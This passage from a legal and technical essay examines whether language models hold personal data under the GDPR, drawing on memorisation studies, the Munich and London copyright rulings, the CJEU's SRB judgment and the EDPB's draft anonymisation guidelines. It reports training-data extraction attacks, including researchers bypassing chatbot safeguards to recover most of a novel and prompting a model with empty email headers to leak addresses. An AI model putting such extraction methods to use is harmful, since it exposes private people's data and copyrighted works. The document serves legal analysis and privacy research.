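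Authorities have understandable reasons to avoid ruling on whether a particular model holds personal data. They can examine the legal basis for training, the information given to the public and the handling of complaints without testing the model's parameters. If a developer claims its model is anonymous but cannot document this, paragraph 57 of the opinion allows them to fault the developer for that alone. A finding that a model is anonymous would also be risky, because a new attack could soon disprove it.

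Without decisions, however, nobody knows what evidence would satisfy an authority, or whether the Danish, French and Irish authorities would reach the same conclusion from the same test results. The Board cannot use its procedure for settling disagreements until one of them drafts a decision or departs from the opinion in a concrete case. The courts also have little to review, because the General Court has held that companies cannot challenge an opinion of this kind directly. Organisations that use language models have to rely on predictions like the Danish one, and Kammeradvokaten advised ministries adopting Copilot to plan in advance how they would stop using it.

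## 2025 to 2026: how much models memorise, and what two copyright courts made of it

While the authorities wrote guidance, researchers measured how much text models memorise and worked out how to distinguish memorised text from text a model could predict without having seen it. In November 2025, two copyright courts also ruled on whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on.

### Room for a small part of the training text

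A model that has learned a language can often complete sentences it has never seen. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *How much do language models memorize?* by training models on random sequences of 64 tokens. They drew each token from a list of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits of information and gave no clue to the next one. Any improvement over chance in predicting these sequences therefore had to come from memorisation.

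The researchers trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on increasingly large sets of sequences. The models memorised small sets completely. With larger sets, the total amount memorised stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice the precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model of this size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. They put that text at around 7 terabytes, which must be too low because it allows less than half a byte per token. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) count 50 tokens as about 38 words, which would make 15 trillion tokens about 11 trillion words, or some 60 terabytes of plain text. The model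 has room for roughly one part in 17,000 of that. Even if good compression shrank the text to a tenth of its size, less than a thousandth of it would fit, and the model also needs some of that capacity for grammar and general knowledge.

This supports Hamburg's point that nobody can reconstruct the training data as a whole. But 3.6 gigabytes could still hold some 13,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*, which has about 270,000 characters, without any compression. A date of birth within an eighty-year span takes about 15 bits, roughly what four parameters can store. If the model did nothing else and needed no space for the names, it could hold almost two billion birthdays. This arithmetic doesn't show whether the model kept Anna Berg's birthday.

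The figure of 3.6 bits is also uncertain, because it comes from small models and random data. An earlier estimate based on invented facts was about 2 bits, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits in another set-up. Even that figure would give the larger model a capacity of 0.8 gigabytes, so the conclusion stays the same.

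Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text from which they had carefully removed duplicates. Once the training set was large enough, the models completed passages from it hardly more often than passages they had never seen, and the researchers attributed the remaining successes to generalisation. They also predicted that a standard membership inference attack on most modern models would do no better than chance on the average passage. Developers can fairly cite both results, but only for text without duplicates and for the average passage. These limits matter because web pages repeat one another and the Board's test is not about averages.

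### Some books almost whole

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, looked at particular works instead of averages, testing 200 books on 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They took a 100-token passage starting about every ten characters, gave the model the first half and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the second half. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because to reach it the model has to give the 50 tokens an average probability of about 87% each.

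Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, the online collection the researchers sampled. But the passages the researchers could extract from the model covered about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel and nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, the model wrote out nearly the whole book. The extractable passages covered less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, by one of the authors who had sued Meta.

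To rule out lucky guessing, the researchers ran the same test on books published after the model's training had ended. In one book, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, the model had about a one in 10 quadrillion chance of producing even the most likely of some 62,000 passages. The high probabilities for *Harry Potter* therefore cannot come from a general ability to predict English prose.

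Pythia 12B, a smaller model, was also trained on Books3 but had memorised less than half a percent of the Harry Potter novel. A text's presence in the training data is therefore weak evidence that the model contains it, which supports the Board's decision to examine models one by one.

Chatbots from commercial developers are harder to test, because outsiders cannot see their parameters and the developers add safeguards. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four of them. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, which makes coincidence very unlikely even when nobody outside the company knows the training data. They recovered the following shares of the first Harry Potter novel in single runs:

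| Model | Share recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% or less of a book, and these models have since had several successors. Still, the results weaken any general claim that safeguards stop commercial chatbots from reproducing memorised text.

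### Telling memory from a good guess

A chatbot will repeat a sentence on request, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Morris and colleagues had argued from such cases that producing a text does not prove that a model memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) accepts this problem but rejects the conclusion that extraction is unreliable evidence. It proposes running the same test on similar text that the model cannot have seen, and claiming memorisation only where the model does clearly better on the text in question than on the unseen text.

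They applied this to OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from later articles. When the model had to supply ten tokens, it got 7.54% of the older passages exactly right. The researchers used the later articles to set the false-positive rate, which was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore have been ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the two rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, so a match of that length was much better evidence of memorisation.

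This is a problem for data protection because many personal details are short. A telephone number or an email address may take only about ten tokens, the length at which false positives were common. An authority checking whether a model holds such details therefore needs a comparison with people who were not in the training data, even more than a court examining a novel needs one with unseen text.

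Cooper and colleagues also separated what a model has memorised from what someone could realistically extract from it. They found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some memorised passages would take several times the age of the universe to appear, even at a thousand attempts per second. The 12.3% figure is closer to the GDPR's test of realistic means, while the 68.5% figure is more relevant to the claim that a model stores only general patterns.

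Tests for exact copies, by contrast, find too little. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) allowed up to five token changes in a 50-token passage and searched many likely continuations instead of only one. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, the share of extractable passages rose from 0.61% to 2.57%, while the rate for unseen articles stayed near zero. Developers who check only whether the most likely continuation is an exact copy could therefore miss about three quarters of the passages this method finds. For personal data, however, "nearly exact" needs a narrower definition, because changing one digit of a telephone number can make it someone else's.

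### Email addresses and telephone numbers

The studies of personal data seem to contradict one another because they controlled for different things. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) checked by hand 483 real email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses in the training data of the Pythia models. They then gave each model the text that came before each detail in the original document. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, completed 13.6% of the details exactly. Its rate was 19.6% for email addresses and 3.3% for telephone numbers without a country code. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, completed 2.7% of all the details.

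These rates are high, but the main experiment had no comparison with unseen details. A model may work out an email address if the preceding text contains the person's name and employer. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility in 32 languages. The largest model in the study completed about 1% of email addresses and 0.2% of telephone numbers. In the successful cases, the prompt usually contained most of the answer, such as a fax number that differed from the telephone number by one or two digits. When the researchers excluded prompts with such clues, the success rate fell to almost zero.

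That is a serious objection to raw leakage rates, but it doesn't show that the models had memorised nothing. A model may have memorised an address it could also have guessed, and leaving out all the easy cases removes such addresses too. The models in the study were also less prone to leaking. Comparing seen and unseen details under the same conditions is fairer to both sides.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) concerns a model that fills gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right. After further training on emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, the model recovered between 2% and 6% of the email addresses in messages it had seen, depending on where the gap was. For messages it had not seen, the rate never exceeded 0.12%. Telephone numbers showed a similar difference. This is good evidence of memorisation, though it comes from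 a model with extra training on a small collection. The result is most relevant to companies that adapt a model using their own correspondence.

An attacker may not need any clues to extract email addresses from a model. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports on GPT-J-6B, an older model whose original training data included the Enron emails. The researchers gave it an empty email header 5,000 times, and its replies contained on average 374 different addresses from those emails. The count excludes addresses that they could not find in the training data, because models readily generate fake ones. Since company addresses often combine a first name and a surname, a few of the addresses counted might still have matched by chance.

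Dates of birth and other facts need a different test, because a model can express them in many ways. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025), which starts from the GDPR's right to erasure, compares true statements about a person with false ones of the same kind. If a model assigns a clearly higher probability to the real date than to plausible alternatives, general knowledge of what dates look like does not explain the difference well. All the models tested retained substantially more about well-known people than about obscure ones, as Rosenthal had expected.

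Together, the studies make it hard to maintain that language models never hold personal data. They give much less support for a general rate of memorisation, because results vary with the model, the type of detail and how much the prompt reveals. None provides a figure that an authority could apply to a current commercial model.

### Munich: nine songs in ChatGPT

GEMA, the German society that manages songwriters' rights, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". It argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o stored the lyrics in their parameters. According to Chambers' *The Historic Ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*, OpenAI answered that its models store no specific texts and only reflect statistical patterns. Hamburg's authority had made a similar argument about personal data.

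GEMA had evidence about specific texts, because ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple prompts. The court also considered how likely the models were to produce each successive token. According to Mondaq's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement of Song Lyrics Memorised by ChatGPT*, these probabilities were "often close to 100%". Cooper and colleagues use the same kind of measurement but add a comparison with unseen text. Even without that comparison, chance is not a plausible explanation for long lyrics reproduced almost exactly.

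On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA. The court had to decide whether the models contained a "reproduction" of the lyrics, a term it interpreted broadly in line with EU copyright directives. It held that the lyrics could count as reproduced even though they existed only as probability values spread over many parameters. According to CMS's summary, it was enough that the model could output them recognisably when prompted. The court therefore treated the lyrics in the model and the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers as two separate infringements.

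OpenAI also relied on an exception that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted that this covers copies made while assembling training data, but not the lyrics memorised in the finished model (Meese (2025), *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany (Hogan Lovells), and largely granted GEMA's claims for information and damages. It dismissed a claim that attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights (Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025)).

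The judgment was not final: Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* reports that OpenAI announced an appeal, and Ahmed and colleagues described the case as under appeal in January 2026. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court mistook an accidental side effect of training for copying, and that its reading defeats the purpose of the mining exception. It is reasonable to doubt whether accidental retention should make a developer liable, but the objection does not explain how a model could recite nine songs that its parameters did not contain.

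### London: a model without copies

A week earlier, on 4 November, the English High Court had decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty, which licenses photographs, had originally brought a much wider claim. It dropped the part about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped its copyright claim about the generated images after Stability blocked the prompts in question, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*.

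The remaining copyright claim was about imports. British law prohibits bringing an article into the country if the importer knows or should know that it is an "infringing copy". Under section 27(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, that term includes an article whose making would have infringed copyright if it had happened in Britain (Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Getty argued that the model met this definition because making it had involved copying Getty's photographs.

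The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed that an "article" can be something intangible, such as a file of parameters. She also found evidence that Getty's photographs were in the training data, and held that downloads in Britain counted as imports (Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The claim failed because the file did not contain the photographs, and copying them during training was not enough to make the file a copy. She wrote that after training "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025), and described the parameters as purely the product of learned patterns and features.

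Getty won only a limited trade mark claim, because early versions of Stable Diffusion had sometimes generated images with Getty's watermark. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists an appeal as pending.

### Why the courts reached different answers

The rulings differ mostly because of what the parties argued and proved. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty never claimed Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. The judge therefore did not have to choose between competing tests of what the parameters contained, and her description of the parameters is weak authority for models in general. GEMA's case centred on storage, and it had near-identical lyrics as evidence.

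The type of model and the works involved also matter. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, and a language model can repeat them token by token. Getty's claim concerned millions of photographs, most of which an image generator was unlikely to retain individually. But researchers had recovered some training images from image generators by 2023, so the type of model alone does not determine whether a work is retained. If there had been such evidence for a particular Getty photograph, the English judge would have faced a much harder question.

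The statutes only partly explain the disagreement about storage, because English law also treats electronic storage of a work as copying. They mainly affected which questions reached the court. GEMA could sue over reproduction in the model and in its answers. Getty no longer had a claim over outputs, and the training had taken place abroad, so it had to argue that a rule about imported goods covered a file of parameters. Still, the Munich court treated the ability to reproduce a text as proof that the model contains it, and it is unclear whether an English court would accept that inference.

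Neither judgment decides the question under the GDPR. Copyright protects original expression, so a model could reveal Anna Berg's birthday to anyone who asks without infringing copyright. A song known to millions is also much more likely to recur in the training data than a date on an old sports club page. But if the Munich court's reasoning is right, spreading information over many parameters does not by itself prevent a model from containing it. That would undermine the technical half of Hamburg's argument. It would still leave open whether a private person's details are in the model and how easily somebody could extract them.

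### What the court cases brought out

OpenAI had already made a similar argument about statistical patterns to the Italian authority, which never had to rule on it. In Munich, OpenAI's opponent had an interest in proving the argument wrong, and brought nine sets of lyrics and the prompts that had produced them. The court had to decide whether those lyrics were in the models at issue. The Danish and Hamburg papers had instead reasoned from general descriptions of how models work, without testing whether a particular model could reproduce a particular person's data.

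The English case also revealed information a developer would be unlikely to volunteer. The judge considered internal exchanges at Stability about how often Getty's watermark appeared, and held that if the model had been an infringing copy, the company would have known or had reason to know. The Danish state agencies had no comparable way to get test results from Microsoft.

But a court decides only what the parties leave in dispute. Getty dropped its claim about generated images once Stability had blocked the prompts. A data protection authority, by contrast, can investigate on its own initiative and ask for tests of the model behind the filter, even if nobody has complained about a particular output.

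## September 2025 to 2026: the legal test of identifiability is rewritten

Whether a model holds personal data depends on what it contains, which the copyright courts had to decide, and also on who could use the contents to identify someone. *Breyer* had left room for the relative approach, under which the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for another. The Court of Justice adopted that approach on 4 September 2025. Within three months, the Commission proposed writing its own version into the GDPR, and in July 2026 the Board published a draft to replace the 2014 guidance on anonymisation.

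### Coded comments about a failed bank

The case began with the collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether the bank's shareholders and creditors should receive compensation. It let them comment on its preliminary decision once they had proved who they were and what they had owned. They submitted 23,822 comments. The SRB stored the comments separately from the names and gave each comment a random 33-digit code, which only the SRB could match to a name. In June 2019 it passed 1,104 of the comments to Deloitte, the firm that had prepared a valuation for it.

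Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor agreed with them. The General Court annulled the Supervisor's decision in 2023 because he had not examined whether the comments were personal data from Deloitte's point of view. The Supervisor appealed with the EDPB's support, and the Commission supported the SRB.

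In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU rejected the Supervisor's argument that coded data remain personal data for everyone as long as somebody has the key. It held that such data do not have to be treated as personal data "in all cases and for every person". The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be for Deloitte, provided that it could not match the comments to names or identify the people who wrote them in some other way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information.

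The Court did not decide whether Deloitte met these conditions. The complaint concerned the duty to inform people of who will receive their data. That duty applies when an organisation collects the data, so identifiability had to be judged only from the SRB's point of view. The Supervisor won the appeal, although the Court rejected its general argument.

A further limit, which matters more for AI, is that information that is not personal data for one organisation can become personal data when that organisation makes it available to someone with realistic means of identifying the person. It is then personal data for the recipient and, indirectly, for the organisation that passed it on.

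The Court of Justice of the EU also held that a personal opinion always relates to the person who expressed it, with no need to analyse its content, purpose or effect. If a model reproduces a private person's forum post about politics, its developer could hardly argue that the post does not relate to its author. The post would still be personal data only if someone could identify the author.

The Board had therefore backed the losing side on the main point while it was working on AI models. The Court heard the case on 7 November 2024, two days after the Board's stakeholder event. But Opinion 28/2024 still fits the judgment fairly well, because it already made the result depend on who can access a model and how.

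### One model, three holders

The judgment is not about AI, so applying it to a language model is extrapolation, and a court might disagree. Suppose a model has memorised Anna Berg's date of birth from the sports club page and gives it in reply to a simple question, unless a filter blocks the answer.

The developer is in much the same position as the SRB. It has the parameters, can switch off the filter and may still have the training data to check the answer against, so for the developer, the model holds personal data.

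A bank whose staff send prompts to the developer's servers is more like Deloitte, because the staff cannot see the parameters or remove the filter. The model may be anonymous for the bank if the filter reliably withholds the date, however the staff phrase the question, but if an ordinary question produces the date, the bank can identify Berg as easily as the developer can. The bank might also argue that it does not hold the model, and that the GDPR therefore covers only the prompts it sends and the answers it receives.

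Somebody who downloads the parameters has no comparable defence. They can run the model without the filter and repeat the question a thousand times. They probably lack the training data, but they may be able to check the date on the web. For them, the model holds personal data. Since the developer made the model available to them, it would indirectly be personal data for the developer too, even if the developer had deleted its training data and could no longer confirm the date.

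A model developer's position is only partly comparable to Deloitte's. The SRB kept names and comments apart, but a language model that has memorised Berg's birthday retains the link between the name and the date, so there is no separate key for the developer to withhold. The judgment would be more useful to a hospital that replaces patients' names with codes before training a model and never shares the key. It gives only limited support to Rosenthal's idea that a model holds no personal data for a company that just uses it to tidy up contracts. The Court looked at what Deloitte was able to do with the comments, and a company with an unfiltered model can ask it about Berg at any time.

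### The Commission's new definition

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which included three new sentences for the definition of personal data. The law firm Kennedys, in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, sees them as codifying the relative approach. Information about a person would not be personal data for everyone merely because somebody else can identify that person, and it would not be personal data for an organisation that itself has no realistic means of identifying them.

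This part of the proposal follows the judgment fairly closely. But the proposal also provided that information does not become personal data for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify the person, as datenschutz notizen explains. That is hard to reconcile with the Court's position on making data available to others. If a small firm adapted a model, lacked the skill to attack it, and published the parameters, it could have treated the model as anonymous under the proposed wording, even if specialists were likely to download it and extract somebody's address.

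The Commission also wanted the power to specify when coded data stop being personal data for certain organisations. It would do this through implementing acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under an existing law. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Another provision would allow some processing of sensitive data that end up in training data incidentally.

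The Board and the Supervisor replied on 10 February 2026 with *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026), which urged the legislators not to adopt the new definition. They thought it went far beyond "a mere codification of CJEU jurisprudence" (the case law of the Court of Justice), and they accused the Commission of selecting one element of a single judgment. They also opposed the implementing acts because these could in effect change the scope of data protection law. According to PPC Land, they wanted the authorities to keep applying the definition under the control of the courts. The authorities have an interest in that outcome, and they had just lost the argument about coded data in court. Still, the judgment supports their objection to the sentence on later recipients.

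The EDPB and EDPS were less critical of the provisions on AI training. They considered Article 88c unnecessary because Opinion 28/2024 had already confirmed that legitimate interests can be a legal basis. As noyb's *Digital Omnibus* points out, companies would still have to carry out the usual three-step assessment. The EDPB and EDPS accepted that developers cannot always keep sensitive data out of training sets, but asked for a more clearly limited exemption and for safeguards throughout a system's life.

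### Where the law stands

White reports that member states had opposed the new definition since February. By 21 May it was gone from the compromise text, along with two more of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

The position that the member states agreed on 21 October leaves the definition unchanged but adds rules on pseudonymisation. Under its article on AI, companies could process personal data to develop and run AI systems and models on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Many developers already do this, but its legality has been disputed. People would keep their right to object (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. noyb said in *AI* (2026) that the member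 states had created "massive loopholes for AI".

One proposal in the negotiations, a new Article 29a described in a Council of the EU working paper, would require the Board to issue an Article 64(2) opinion on pseudonymisation and anonymisation, with criteria for deciding when coded data no longer let others identify people. According to Rudl, the October position also relies on the Board for technical and legal guidance. The authorities would then use the same procedure as for AI models to settle much of what the Commission had wanted to settle itself.

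None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and the final negotiations can start only after that. Its political camps were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). As of December 2026, the existing definition therefore applies as the Court interpreted it in the SRB case.

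### Anonymous for whom?

The Board adopted its draft guidelines on anonymisation on 7 July 2026. Anyone could comment from 8 July to 30 October (EDPB). Unlike participants in the one-day event before the opinion on AI models, commenters had the full text and months to respond.

The draft incorporates the SRB judgment into the assessment. Anyone who wants to anonymise data must first establish for whom the data should be anonymous, then examine what each of those parties could realistically do to identify people. A company acting on another party's behalf shares that party's perspective. If an online shop sends customer records to an agency for analysis, and the shop can identify the customers, the records are personal data for the agency too. An independent research institute that receives patient records from a hospital for its own purposes has its own perspective. By the same logic, a cloud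 company that stores a model for its developer could not call the model anonymous just because its own staff never query it.

In 2024, Hamburg had suggested that attacks on models might not count because they may be illegal. In its draft, the EDPB accepts that one can usually assume people will obey the law, but not where evidence such as weak enforcement or earlier breaches in similar situations shows a concrete risk that they won't. It also expects AI agents to make identification cheaper and faster, which could make attacks realistic that are unrealistic today.

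The draft definition of anonymisation does not require anyone to delete the original data, which supports Stalla-Bourdillon's reading of the opinion. But keeping the originals can stop shared information from being anonymous. In one example, a media company shares supposedly anonymous information but keeps the source material on poorly protected servers. Hackers could obtain and combine both, so the information is not anonymous for them, and the company has to improve its security and test again.

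There are two ways to carry out the assessment. Under the contextual approach, the assessor examines each party's access, knowledge and resources. This follows the legal standard closely, but the assessor may overlook someone with the means to identify people. Under the simplified approach, the assessor ignores the differences between the parties and considers whether identification is possible at all. Data that pass this test are safely anonymous, but failing it does not prove that data are personal. They may still be anonymous for the parties who matter, so the assessor can switch to the contextual approach.

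A developer whose model runs only on its own servers would probably need the contextual approach, because its case depends on limited access to the model. The two approaches differ little for a model that anyone can download, since the developer has to consider almost every kind of recipient.

### Three criteria

The draft turns the three risks of 2014 into three criteria. Data that meet all three count as anonymous, while data that fail any of them need further analysis.

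*No Record Isolation* means that the data contain no unique combination of values relating to one person. *No Linkage* concerns matching the data with other information about the same person. Opinion poll answers are likely to meet this criterion if they include no demographic details and nobody has recorded them elsewhere. Like the 2014 tests, both criteria suit tables better than a model's parameters.

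The Board changed the inference criterion more, making it usable for models. Under *No Inference*, an inference counts against anonymity only if it is "specific and meaningful". It is specific if it concerns a single identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, rely on the data under assessment, and not be available from general knowledge or data about the population at large.

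In the Board's simplest example, somebody reads that green is a popular colour and infers that Connor likes green. That inference is personal data about Connor, but the statement that green is popular is not. Likewise, a bank may learn from old loans that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and use this to assess a new applicant. This affects the applicant, who was not in the loan data, but does not make that data personal data about them. Under the 2014 wording, almost any predictive model failed the test for inference. Now a model fails only if it reveals something about a person *because* that person's data went into it.

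The guidelines briefly cover AI models. Paragraph 82 groups them with data that have been aggregated to represent correlations, which is close to Denmark's comparison of a model to a statistical report. But the EDPB reaches a different conclusion. If someone can prompt a model with what they know about a person and elicit a new inference that is specific and meaningful, the model violates the criterion. This supports Rosenthal's view of the prompt as a key. For attacks that extract data from supposedly anonymous models, the draft refers back to Opinion 28/2024.

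### A model trained twice

Applying the criterion requires knowing whether an inference about a person relied on that person's data. Paragraph 71 sets out three ways to find out. The best is to trace the steps that led to the inference, which is rarely practical with billions of parameters. The next best is to compare data produced with the person's records to data produced without them. If neither is possible, the assessor can show that the inference could have come from general knowledge or information about the wider population, which creates a rebuttable presumption.

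Footnote 43 puts the comparison in mathematical terms. *D* is the original dataset, and *D′* is a copy without any data about John Smith. *A* is the process meant to make the data anonymous, and its results are *A(D)* and *A(D′)*. If an inference about Smith works equally well with both results, it cannot depend on his data, because *D′* contains none.

The Board did not apply this to a language model, so the following example and its figures are invented. Let *A* be the training of a model. A developer trains one model on all its data and a second on the same data without anything about Anna Berg, then asks each model every question 1,000 times.

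| What the models have to supply | Correct answers, trained with Berg's data | Correct answers, trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Her date of birth | 400 | 0 |
| Her work email address, given her name and employer | 610 | 605 |
| Her home town | 150 | 90 |

The date of birth clearly depends on her records. Both models can build the email address without them, from the usual pattern of first name, surname and company. Luo and colleagues had suggested that apparent leaks of email addresses might arise in the same way. It is uncertain whether the home town depends on her records, because training involves chance and even two models trained on identical data give somewhat different answers. The developer would have to train several models of each kind to see whether a gap of 60 is unusual.

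The comparison also works for false statements. If a model generates a claim that the journalist committed the crimes he reported on, and the claim disappears when the developer leaves out everything by and about him, the claim depended on his data. It is less clear whether the draft would count this. The EDPB judges identification techniques by whether they produce accurate results, but Opinion 28/2024 expressly includes inaccurate information inferred by a model.

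This test supplies part of the legal explanation missing from the opinion. A model's tendency to produce Berg's birthday exists only because of her records, so it is information relating to her even before anyone prompts the model. Hamburg could object that every training record changes the parameters slightly, so a model would relate to everyone in its training data. The Board answers this by comparing inferences about the person rather than parameters. It adds in a footnote that the data must lead to a "significantly different" belief about the person, but again sets no figure for what is significant.

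The result also depends on removing all of Berg's data. The developer would have to find every page that mentions her, including those that use a nickname, and distinguish her from other people called Anna Berg. If it missed a copy of the club page, both models might output her birthday, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that the output didn't depend on her records. Even a clear difference between the models would show only that the information relates to her. Someone must still be able to obtain it by realistic means.

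### A guarantee instead of a second model

The same comparison is at the heart of differential privacy, the method of adding random noise during training. In its basic form, the method guarantees for any two datasets that differ by one person's data, and for every possible set of results *E*, that

P[*A(D)* ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × P[*A(D′)* ∈ *E*].

Under differential privacy, including a person's data in training can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. The developer chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives stronger protection. Suppose a model trained without Berg's data has a one in 29,000 chance of guessing her birthday. If ε is 1, including her data can raise that chance to no more than about one in 10,700. If ε is 8, the limit is about one in ten, which protects her very little. An authority therefore learns almost nothing from a developer's report that it used differential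 privacy unless the developer also gives the value of ε.

The guarantee also covers repeated questions, because a series of answers counts as a result. In a hundred independent guesses, the model trained without her data would have about a 0.34% chance of giving the right date at least once. With ε at 1, including her data could raise that chance to at most 0.94%. This limit holds only if the guarantee covers everything about her. If it covers only single documents and she appears in five, her data could multiply the probability by up to e⁵, or about 148, instead of e.

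Comparing two trained models gives a measurement for only one person and only the questions the developer thought of. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that covers every person and every question, and the developer can prove it without training a second model. However, it makes the model less accurate and often makes training more expensive.

Retraining soon becomes impractical. If training a model takes a month, retraining it without each of 1,000 people's data in turn would occupy the same computers for more than 83 years. A developer could instead leave out a random half of the people in each run. After 20 runs, each person's data would have been in about ten models and absent from about ten, so the developer could make a rough comparison for everyone. But the developer would still have to train 20 models, each on half the data, and a model trained on less data may memorise differently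 from the one the developer wants to release.

The method is more realistic for a hospital or a company that adapts an existing model with its own documents, because it can repeat the adaptation without retraining the original model. The comparison then shows what those documents added, but not what the original model had already memorised. For the largest models, developers will probably have to use the third option in paragraph 71 and compare a model's success with what anyone could have guessed, much as Cooper and colleagues did with unseen articles. The Board gave a deleted dataset as an example of when that option is available, but did not specify whether the cost of a second training run is also a good enough reason.

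## How far expertise, consultation and coordination explain the outcome

In 2023 and 2024 the authorities argued from general descriptions of AI and reached opposite conclusions. A comparison of two models, like the one in the Board's 2026 draft, would have given them something to measure. By December 2024 the Board had a common text, with 26 EU members in favour and one against. The authorities' documents only partly support the obvious explanation, that they knew too little about the technology at first and then learned more.

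### The same research, different conclusions

Ignorance of the research does not fully explain the split. Among the authorities that denied that models hold personal data, Denmark's cited less of the research than those that disagreed, but Hamburg's did not.

| Document | Technical basis | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Danish guidance, October 2023 | Names two types of attack, cites no study of them | Models are not personal data, "as a clear starting point" |
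| Hamburg paper, July 2024 | Nine research papers, including those on GPT-2 and ChatGPT | No large language model stores personal data |
| Irish request, September 2024 | OWASP's material on two attacks, the 2018 article by Veale and colleagues | None, since the authority was asking the Board |
| Board's opinion, December 2024 | 19 references in three footnotes | It depends on the model |
| Danish government memo, October 2025 | Hamburg's description of models, OpenAI's safety tests, Copilot's known behaviour | Copilot's models most likely hold personal data |

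The HmbBfDI and the EDPB both cited the experiments that extracted training text from GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The HmbBfDI cited the GPT-2 paper for its remark that memorisation can be hard to discover, and the EDPB cited it as an example of research showing that extraction is possible. Both readings were accurate, because the researchers recovered personal details but found the work laborious.

Hamburg's paper also mentions an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which researchers strengthened one feature inside a model until the chatbot talked only about the Golden Gate Bridge. The HmbBfDI used this to show that nobody can adjust a model selectively without risking its overall function. But the researchers could only strengthen a feature the model already had, and a feature for one bridge is more specific than a general pattern of language. The experiment therefore fits poorly with Hamburg's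 claim that models keep only such patterns.

The Board's list is longer but uneven. Of the six works it cited as examples of extraction, only the GPT-2 paper reports recovering personal details from a language model. Two are about reconstructing faces, and the others are a catalogue of attacks, a legal article and a discussion of what privacy should mean for language models. The list on inference includes a paper about guessing people's characteristics from text a user supplies, which doesn't show what a model kept from training. Another entry is an online reading list. The newest paper is dated 15 November 2024, so the drafters were still adding research ten days after the stakeholder event.

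### What evidence would have changed their minds

The Danish lawyers at Kammeradvokaten used Hamburg's account of how language models work and quoted its statement that training removes references to specific individuals, but reached the opposite conclusion. They added one fact, that language models are well known to reproduce personal data, but Hamburg had not denied that models sometimes do this.

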